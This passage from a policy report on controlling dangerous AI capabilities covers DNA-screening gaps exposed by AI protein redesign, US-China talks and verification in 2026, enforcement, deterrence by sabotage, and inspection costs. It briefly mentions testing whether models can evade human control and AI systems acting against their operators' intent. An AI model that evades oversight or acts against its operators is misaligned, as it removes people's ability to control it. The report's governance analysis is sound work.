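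AI also makes screening harder because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its genetic sequence no longer resembles the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) designed more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the variants. After the developers updated their software, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so how many would have been harmful is unknown. The result is still encouraging because suppliers could install the improved software before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness.

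High detection rates at some DNA suppliers do not protect against weak screening at others. If suppliers with 80% of the market caught 97% of dangerous orders and the rest caught none, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face about a 78% chance of detection. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, as Khan's network looked for countries with weak export controls. Suppliers also rarely compare records of refused orders, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA on their own benchtop machines. The makers of those machines are another point of control, because they could build screening into the equipment.

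### Attacks that still need materials

An AI model can supply some of the knowledge an attacker needs to make a weapon, but not the physical ingredients. The table lists what an attacker would still need and who might notice the attempt to get it or refuse to provide it.

| Type of attack | What the attacker must still obtain | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Governments, IAEA inspectors |
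| Chemical | Large amounts of particular ingredients | Chemical suppliers, customs, police |
| Biological, from a genetic sequence | Synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment | DNA suppliers, equipment makers |
| Biological, from an existing organism | A dangerous strain and the means to grow it | Laboratories and collections that hold strains |
| Cyber | Computers and an internet connection | Hosting companies, the owners of the target |

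Material controls differ widely in strength. Controls on nuclear material are the strongest, and better chatbots do little to weaken them. Chemical weapon ingredients are harder to control because many have ordinary uses, and Aum Shinrikyo bought them through front companies. DNA screening does not stop someone who already has a dangerous strain, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins did.

Material controls are most valuable as a second barrier. Take the earlier example of 1,000 holders who each have a 1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If monitoring by AI developers stops 90% of attempts, and DNA suppliers independently stop 90% of the rest, the yearly risk of a successful attack is about 10%. If the attackers switch to open-weight models, which nobody monitors, only the suppliers' check remains and the risk rises to 63%. To bring it back to 10%, suppliers would have to stop 99%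 of attempts on their own. DNA screening therefore needs to improve as open-weight models become more capable.

A cyber attack has no comparable second barrier. The attacker can rent or hijack computers almost anywhere, and the whole attack may take less time than the delivery of a DNA order. Once a capable model is downloadable, most of the remaining protection has to come from the owners of the systems under attack. Staged access gives them a head start of a few months, but this helps only if they install the patches, which many organisations had failed to do before the EternalBlue attacks.

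## Diplomacy and enforcement among many parties

American safeguards don't apply to a model that a Chinese company publishes, and a customer turned away by one DNA supplier can try another abroad. Controls on chips, weights and materials therefore work much better if governments adopt them together and act against violators. Both are hard, and enforcement is probably harder.

### Four designs

| Design | Who must agree | Whom it binds | What happens to those outside |
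|---|---|---|---|
| US-China bargain | Two governments | Both governments and the companies under their laws | Both governments press them to follow |
| Club of chip and cloud suppliers | The few governments with jurisdiction over the main suppliers | Suppliers, and their customers through conditions of sale | They get fewer chips and less cloud computing, or none |
| Universal treaty with an inspectorate | Nearly every government | Every government that ratifies | Very little, unless members restrict trade with them |
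| National laws made to match | Each country for itself | Everyone in the countries that pass the law | Nothing automatic, though members can treat them as risky |

One way to compare these designs is to ask what each would do about a five-person company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on eight rented GPUs, in a country that took no part in the talks.

A US-China bargain would need the fewest signatures and cover most frontier developers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes this form. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in 1967 and then pressed other governments to sign. Most did, but France and China stayed out until 1992.

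Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether it is depends on what each government wants and how far it trusts the other to comply. Let g be how much a government prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead of a restrained rival, and l how much worse off it would be if it held back alone than if both raced. If c is its confidence that the rival will comply, restraint pays when

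c ≥ l/(g + l)

If l is four times g, the government must be at least 80% confident that its rival will comply. Verification can provide some of that confidence. If the government would rather win alone, g is negative and no amount of confidence is enough without a penalty or a reward. More parties make the condition harder to meet. A government that is 95% sure of each of ten independent rivals is only 60% sure that all ten will comply.

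The bargain would affect the small company mainly by cutting off its supply of new models, since Beijing could order Chinese developers to stop publishing weights. The company could keep using the model it already has unless its own government banned its use.

**A supplier club** needs the consent of only a few governments, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with a few governments, after India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States drew up a version for AI in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and excluded rivals such as China. The Commerce Department cancelled it two days before it would have taken effect.

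The club's rules would affect the small company through its cloud provider, which might have to check the company's identity or refuse it service. But eight GPUs are an ordinary order, and the company could get them from a supplier outside the club. China is offering to be such a supplier, and a club that excludes many countries gives it more customers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

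**A universal treaty** would leave fewer places to hide dangerous AI capabilities, but the more governments must agree, the easier it is for one to block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later, several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. Talks on AI have a universal forum in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though it is far from being an inspection body. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes its first session, for which the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva.

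Treaties like the Chemical Weapons Convention seldom address companies directly. Under an AI version of that treaty, a small company would have to declare itself to an office of its own government, and inspectors would know about the company only if that office knew about it.

Countries can adopt **matching national laws** without a treaty. The closest working model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes recommendations, its members assess each other's laws, and it lists countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as risky, which gives governments that never joined a strong reason to comply. The standards reach individuals through banks, which check their customers' identity. Implementation is the usual weakness, and the task force's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries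 had satisfactory rules on paper but many had trouble making them work.

Matching AI laws would require regulators in different countries to agree on what counts as dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that American and Chinese experts share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It calls such discussions "delicate but doable". They are delicate because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to knowing how to build it.

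All four designs eventually require a government with jurisdiction to pass a law, officials to enforce it, and businesses to comply. Suppose 90% of countries pass the law, 70% of those enforce it, and 80% of cloud companies there obey. The rule then covers about half the market, and people who want to avoid it will look for providers in the other half. Resolution 1540 has the same problem where countries pass laws but don't enforce them. A US-China bargain suits frontier training because those two governments have authority over most of the developers. For small holders, matching laws seem the best of the four designs, mainly because the other three eventually need them.

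### The US-China talks of 2026

According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the only round of AI talks between the United States and China under President Biden, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

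Talks resumed in September 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite accusations of AI theft. At the time, President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

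Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is in November. The American version includes both items but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

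Xinhua's text doesn't define "incident". An attack by an AI system on a power grid would presumably count. It is less clear whether either government would have to report that thieves had copied a company's model weights, or that a developer was about to publish a model with a dangerous ability. Those events most affect how many actors hold dangerous capabilities, and a government might prefer to keep quiet about both.

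Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the dialogue and channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. They could be useful for that purpose. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it. A working channel would let the accused government answer within those minutes, though the other side might not believe the answer.

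Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He left the scope unclear, referring first to human involvement in "any military decisions" and then to a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". These are very different rules, since some warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot.

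Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's account mentioned only a general principle of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Without an agreed text, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement. Even a precise text on this subject would cover only the two countries' armed forces, not companies, criminal groups or individuals.

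Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Turning promises into checkable claims

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a more detailed plan, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team with researchers from both countries, draw lessons from past cooperation and ask what the two governments could verify about AI.

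There are several precedents, most of them modest. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, until American accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, and the next year they helped Ghana convert a Chinese-built research reactor so that it no longer needed highly enriched uranium. Neither country inspected the other's weapons as part of this work.

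Drug enforcement may be a better guide to controlling small holders. Xinhua reports that American and Chinese police recently worked together to solve several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects. The understanding between the two rivals reached private sellers because each government used its own police. But this cooperation took years of American pressure, and China has more to gain from good relations than from protecting drug dealers, which might not be true of a successful AI company.

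Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "We develop AI safely" is too broad to check, so a developer might instead claim "we ran this test on this model before releasing it". They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight includes audits and staff interviews, proof includes certificates signed by a chip, and infrastructure includes sensors in a data centre.

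Proof-based methods have support in China too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which Tsinghua University republished, recommends tamper-evident records of which model a developer ran and what it did. Cryptography can prove these facts to an outsider without revealing the weights. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly proposes that the parties check a narrow set of claims and keep models, training data and customer data private.

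Shih and colleagues acknowledge considerable limits. Their mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take further research, testing and work with officials and companies. They also discuss how the two sides could develop technology they both trust, since neither would rely on a sensor that only the other had designed. These mechanisms concern what two governments could learn about frontier developers. Proof that a company tested its model properly does not help once someone outside the company has removed the model's safeguards.

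### From evidence to penalty

Enforcement usually begins with ambiguous evidence. An inspector might find that a data centre used 5% more electricity than its declared work required, or an agency might hear that a company had trained an unregistered model. There will often be an innocent explanation, so inspectors who make accusations without asking for one will sometimes accuse innocent people. But asking gives a violator time to hide the evidence.

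Attribution means working out who is responsible. After a cyber attack, investigators have to trace the machines, then the people who used them, and then any government behind those people. The American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame the Russian military for the NotPetya attack of June 2017. The FBI needed nearly seven years to name a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters. With AI, it is also possible that a system did something its operator had not intended. The victim may then have to decide whether to treat an accident, a crime and an act of war differently before knowing which one occurred.

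After attribution, someone has to decide whether a violation occurred and what to do about it. In a US-China bargain, the accuser and the accused are the only parties, so there is no judge. Both countries also have a veto in the UN Security Council. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN-backed investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The following year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto by voting to let the treaty's own inspectorate name those responsible. An AI treaty could give its inspectorate this power from the start, though the governments most worried about an accusation would resist it.

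Governments could also agree in advance on what should trigger a response. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing in advance should shorten arguments about whether to act, though the parties could still dispute whether a warning sign had appeared.

The last step is a penalty, which has to be large enough to matter and small enough that governments will impose it. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild response to the use of nerve gas. A supplier club has a more useful penalty because it can stop selling chips. But a country that the club already excludes has no supply to lose, and the threat does little to deter someone running an open-weight model on hardware they already own.

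### States that won't act, states that can't, and groups with no address

A state that shelters violators stalls enforcement at the last two steps. Investigators may know who is responsible and still be unable to arrest them. American prosecutors charged six Russian military officers over NotPetya and other attacks in 2020, and none has stood trial. Pressure can work if the state wants something badly enough. After seven years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. But seven years is far too slow to stop a group that is still preparing an attack. A powerful state such as Russia or China can also retaliate.

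A weak state may be willing to help with enforcement but lack the means. In 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread from Manila to millions of computers around the world. Investigators soon identified a suspect, a former student, but prosecutors had to drop the charges because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. It passed one within weeks, too late to apply to him. Punishing such a country would achieve little and might leave it even less able to enforce the law. It needs model laws, training, equipment and foreign investigators it can call on. These cost money every year, and until something goes wrong, donor countries may have more urgent uses for that money.

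Governments can't warn, sanction or arrest the members of an anonymous group without knowing who they are, and the members may be in several countries. Police can still go after the services the group uses. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' files. The operation exposed some of the gang's members and damaged its reputation among other criminals, but LockBit was back online within a week. A group with a copied model could recover in the same way, since it needs only another server and a saved copy of the weights.

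A penalty may persuade a government to stop sheltering a group that breaks the rule, but it is less likely to work on a weak government, which didn't choose the violation, or on an anonymous group, which has little reason to fear punishment. An anonymous group has to be stopped before it attacks, through the companies that sell it computing power or materials and the police who hear about it first.

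### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a kind of enforcement that needs no treaty or court. It argues that any great power would act to stop a rival from developing AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, corrupt its training, hack its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. If every leading state knows that its rivals can do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the cold war.

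Deterrence by sabotage solves some problems of ordinary enforcement. The state that feels threatened decides for itself whether to act, and the sabotage of a training run serves as the penalty. Large data centres are visible and fragile enough to make reasonable targets. The main danger is that the attacker has to judge when a rival's project has become intolerable, using the same ambiguous evidence as any inspector. A government that loses a data centre may also retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing these risks by building data centres away from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance and giving rivals more insight into each other's projects.

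The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of states. Two states can mistakenly attack each other in two ways, because either could be the attacker, and ten states can do so in 90. If each of these attacks had an independent 1% chance of happening in a year, the risk of at least one would be about 2% with two states and about 60% with ten. Most pairs of countries are much less suspicious of each other than this assumes, but adding states still raises the risk.

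Sabotage works even less well against small holders. A state can't bomb a model that is running on eight GPUs in an unknown office, and destroying one copy leaves the rest intact. If the office is in a third country, the strike is also an attack on a government that may have done nothing wrong. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the proposal relies on a separate policy of nonproliferation instead of sabotage, with tight control over chips, secure storage of weights and safeguards in the models. Its deterrent therefore applies to states with large, visible projects, and people who copy a finished model fall under the same controls as in every other plan.

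### What one holder can do alone

A developer can also slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

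On that estimate, the world gains one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The gain is small because the company's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes the same difficulty for countries, where whoever slows down alone loses ground to the others. If every frontier developer paused in the same way, the delay might come much closer to six weeks. Most of the benefit therefore depends on other developers also pausing, which verification is meant to make possible.

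The estimate covers only one purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of weights that would create many new holders at once, and better alignment would make Anthropic's own model safer whatever its competitors do. A company that has already paused can also more credibly ask others to do the same. But unilateral restraint seems to do very little to postpone a dangerous capability.

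### Would China cheat, and can anyone count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They make two main objections.

The first is that China would cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record during the Cold War. They also think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader.

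History gives this objection some support, especially the huge Soviet biological weapons programme. But the treaty banning those weapons had no inspectors, and Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation. The argument about motives is also not straightforward. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. China might well welcome rules that slow the leader but reject rules that keep the gap fixed, so the terms would matter more than its general enthusiasm for talks.

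Dodge and Hochberg's other objection is that AI is not a weapon that anyone can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design, with no change that an inspector could see. (They acknowledge that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) The objection is correct about finished models but weaker against limits on large-scale training, because inspectors can count chips and data centres even if they can't count uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier models.

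Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, rather than rely on a treaty. They cite estimates that control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. But they also describe serious gaps in the present controls. For example, a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Closing these gaps requires knowing where chips are and who uses them, which is most of what a treaty inspectorate would also need. Denial also pushes China to build its own supply chain. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Denying these inputs also would not stop a small group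 from downloading a model that a Chinese developer had already published.

### At home first, or ready in advance

LaRoche and Panda also object to the nuclear analogy, but because they want governments to regulate AI at home first. A government can't credibly promise another that its companies will follow a rule if no law requires them to. The domestic obstacles are considerable, even among developers that say they care about safety. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Rival states will find it harder to agree than two companies in the same city.

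The argument is stronger for small holders than for frontier developers, since neither government is likely to restrict its own developers without some assurance about the other's. The public seems to support trying. In a poll from autumn 2026 that josefely quotes, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though the pollsters did not ask what they would give up to slow it down.

Panda and McKeon recommend starting the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. They propose an exchange in which verification experts from different countries would work together. They also warn against planning for the worst case, since a system that must catch every conceivable violation may never satisfy anyone. They stress how much depends on tedious definitions.

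The nuclear test ban supports the case for developing verification methods before a treaty is politically possible. From 1976, an international group of scientists spent nearly two decades working out how to share earthquake data and running trial networks, even though a full ban had little prospect of success. When negotiations finally began in 1994, diplomats had a tested design to start from, and they finished the text in under three years. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. Preparation could not create the missing political will, but it meant governments could no longer use technical disputes as an excuse.

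There may not be two decades to prepare for AI, but preparation costs little compared with a data centre, and much of it would be useful under any of the four designs. The risk is that governments use verification research as a reason to delay rules they could already enforce, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, which requires neither an agreement with a rival nor a new chip.

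## What control costs, and the case for preparing defences instead

Research on verification is cheap, but running the controls may not be, and they also expose secrets, delay useful work and reduce people's freedom. Exposing secrets is a problem mainly at the largest sites. The other burdens are modest while a rule covers a few hundred big data centres, but rise steeply once it has to reach small holders. Some researchers conclude that governments should put more of their effort into defences that still work after a capability has spread.

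### The price of an inspection

The existing inspectorates are small. The IAEA and the OPCW inspect sites in person. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but cannot inspect sites until its treaty enters into force. The table gives 2026 budgets, and its last column divides the verification budget by the number of field checks.

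| Body | Budget | Verification | Staff | Field checks a year | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million | €171.4 million | About 2,500 | Nearly 3,000 | €57,000 |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | €33.2 million | About 500 | 210 | €158,000 |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | About 80% | 340 | None yet | – |

The IAEA's budget comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the number of checks in 2025 comes from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The €57,000 per check pays for much more than an inspector's trip. In 2025 the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. The three divisions that apply safeguards in particular countries receive about €69 million, or €23,000 per check. Most of the rest pays for equipment,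 laboratories, computer systems and analysis.

The OPCW (2025) figure is an upper limit, because the verification budget also covers other work besides these industry inspections. The organisation plans 31 more inspections in 2027 and a verification budget about €1 million larger, which suggests that each extra inspection costs only around €31,000. Much of the expense seems to be the fixed cost of maintaining a trained inspectorate.

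The CTBTO's budgets since 1997 total about $3.1 billion, of which around 80% went to verification (*Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, 2025). Its monitoring network costs about the same however many countries might test a bomb, since the same stations record an explosion wherever it happens. AI has no equivalent, because a small cluster running a copied model gives off no signal that a sensor in another country could detect.

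Governments pay even these sums reluctantly. IAEA members froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although the agency has more nuclear material and more plants to check. The EU complained that members still owed the agency €124.2 million in contributions, nearly a third of the 2025 total. The OPCW had 32 members in arrears and plans only 210 inspections in 2026. In a statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India pressed for a return to the 241 that were normal before the pandemic. The EU worries that a frozen budget at the CTBTO will affect the upkeep of its stations.

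These amounts are tiny for the AI industry, in which Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months. Industry funding could probably cover an AI inspectorate's work. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, propose a global tax on AI developers and users that would rise with a product's potential to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The revenue could pay for extra monitoring, and the tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict access to their most dangerous models. Pan and Cheng concede that nobody yet understands these risks well enough to price them exactly. The tax would also be hard to collect from someone who downloads a harmless model and makes it dangerous.

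### How the bill grows as sites shrink

Nobody seems to have published a full budget for an AI inspectorate. Existing estimates cover single items, such as the $120 billion cost of replacing four million H100 chips with more secure ones. Nuclear safeguards offer a rough guide to running costs. The IAEA spends an average of about €132,000 a year on verification for each of its roughly 1,300 sites. The table multiplies that average by the earlier estimate of the number of AI clusters, which depends on guesses about how owners divide some 20 million H100-equivalents among sites.

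| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Clusters | Yearly cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 320 | €42 million | €3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 800 | €106 million | €44 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3,300 | €436 million | €440 |
| 16 to 100 | 10,000 | €1.3 billion | €3,300 |
| Under 16 | 50,000 | €6.6 billion | €33,000 |

Monitoring the largest sites would cost about a quarter of what the IAEA now spends on verification and would cover 80% of the world's AI computing power. Extending monitoring to every cluster of 16 or more chips would cost around €1.9 billion a year. Inspecting one of the smallest clusters for a year would cost about as much as its chips, which sell for roughly $30,000 each.

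A nuclear plant is a poor model for an office with two servers, which would surely cost less to inspect. If inspections of the smallest clusters cost a tenth as much, they would still come to €3,300 per chip. Large data centres could cost more than the table assumes, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires continuous monitoring there. But even at ten times the price, monitoring the 320 largest sites would cost only about €26 per chip. These figures exclude owners' expenses and the cost of searching for undeclared clusters.

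Bostrom's proposal for everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones is at the far end of the scale. He roughly estimated that it would cost less than 1% of world output. One per cent is now more than $1 trillion a year, which is about $140 per person and some 3,000 times what the three inspectorates spend on verification. Rich countries could pay that, and many already spend more than 1% of output on defence, so the main objections to universal surveillance are not about money.

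### What inspectors see besides violations

Access that lets inspectors judge compliance usually lets them learn other things too. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. As Lamberth and Scharre explain their argument, a government needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure of compliance, but what it sees may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. A deal is possible only if one side can safely give enough access to satisfy the other.

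In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, American intelligence agencies used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that hid the country's weapons. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so anything that exposed the hidden weapons also helped anyone who wanted to kill him.

A register of AI data centres would carry a similar risk. A rival could use it to check that no large cluster is missing, but also to choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Detailed records of what the chips did might show how a company trains its models, which is often its most valuable secret.

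Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that two features make some dual-use technologies harder to control than others. The first is that military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. The second is that the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look exposes a great deal unrelated to the agreement. Control is hardest when a technology has both features, as finished AI models do. A training run on 10,000 chips is a better candidate for control, since few other jobs need so many chips for so long and only a few hundred buildings could house it.

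Daley argues that with AI, progress on one of these problems can worsen another. Each extra form of assurance may expose a valuable secret. Restricting what inspectors see protects the secret but leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis finds more violations but also lets the analyst infer more from the same records. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand closer inspection.

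Suppose two governments exchange hourly records of their data centres' electricity use because the records reveal little beyond when large jobs are running. Two years later, better software might be able to estimate a model's size from the same records. Each government would then want to send less detail, perhaps just as the other's politicians were asking for more. The two governments could agree to delete the records after each check, but neither could prove it had kept no copy.

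Daley applies this argument to a modest agreement, in which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs without limiting them. Both would accept even this only if neither expected a short lead to become lasting dominance, because a government that expected to win outright would give up part of its advantage by announcing its plans. Daley doesn't claim that the two governments have enough in common for such a deal, and notes that verification cannot create a shared interest.

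Baker and colleagues hope to weaken the trade-off by using equipment that both sides trust to examine the sensitive records and report only whether they match the declared work. A government could then show that it was keeping the rules without handing over models, data or code. Such checks might also reduce the cost of existing controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, including chips for harmless uses. If it could check what buyers did with them, it might be able to replace some blanket bans with conditions, and American companies would sell more.

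Such equipment still needs years of development and testing. It could use encryption to hide a model's weights, but it couldn't hide where a data centre is or how much power it draws. Confidential verification may therefore do more to reassure companies that fear theft than governments that fear attack.

### Benefits that controls would delay

A tool that helps attackers may help defenders more. Programmers have long had software that searches other programs for flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that this software became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. Banning it as a cyber weapon would probably have made the internet less safe.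 The example is less reassuring about biology, because people cannot fix their vulnerability to a new virus the way a company fixes its software.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect that seriously enforcing AI nonproliferation would require licences for new models and restrictions on open weights. They ask whether its supporters would also limit the movement of researchers between countries. Some of these measures would hinder the people working on defences, who need to study dangerous models to learn how to stop them.

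How much society loses depends heavily on how long the restrictions last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. A hospital that needs years to test a new model loses little if the model arrives six months late. It would lose much more from a permanent ban on open-weight models, particularly if it cannot send patients' records to an outside company.

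Poorer countries have their own reasons to object to controls, since they have few chips and no frontier developers, and depend on what others sell or give away. In return for inspections, the nuclear system offers such countries help with using nuclear methods in areas such as cancer treatment and farming. The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for this technical cooperation in 2026, three-quarters of what it spends on verification. Twenty countries have joined the agency in the past ten years, and its director general says that such uses are attracting them.

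An AI agreement would probably need a comparable offer, perhaps subsidised computing time or cheap access to hosted models. Pan and Cheng want the experts who design their proposed tax to give particular attention to developing countries' access. But hosted access is worth less than a copy of the model because the host can withdraw it, as happened to Anthropic's customers abroad in June.

### Ordinary users and the people who watch them

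The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes three features that make government action on a technology "extraordinary". The action restricts people because of harm that officials expect but that hasn't happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features should require a stronger justification. The order that removed Fable 5 had all three, since it responded to feared misuse, cut off innocent customers and needed no vote in Congress. A law on DNA screening would have the first two in a milder form, and a legislature would have debated it.

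Rules on large data centres barely affect ordinary people's privacy. But once a dangerous capability can run on home hardware, controlling it means monitoring what people do on their own computers. If software monitored 100 million innocent users with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, 100,000 of them would be wrongly flagged as suspects. AI companies already monitor their own servers for misuse, but their customers can go elsewhere if they object, which people monitored by the state cannot do.

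Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that these powers would keep growing. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and each new one could bring demands for more control. Their examples only partly support this fear. Bombings after the invention of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime, which shows that a legislature can narrow an alarming proposal if it gets the chance to debate it.

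Whoever runs the monitoring also gains power. Baker and colleagues urge particular caution about verification devices that double as enforcement tools. A device that can stop a banned training run could also shut down the computers of a political opponent or a competing company. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but two leading powers could still use it together to hold back everyone else.

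### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thinks trying to hold back a given capability indefinitely is a mistake, and would use the buffer to prepare society before the capability spreads.

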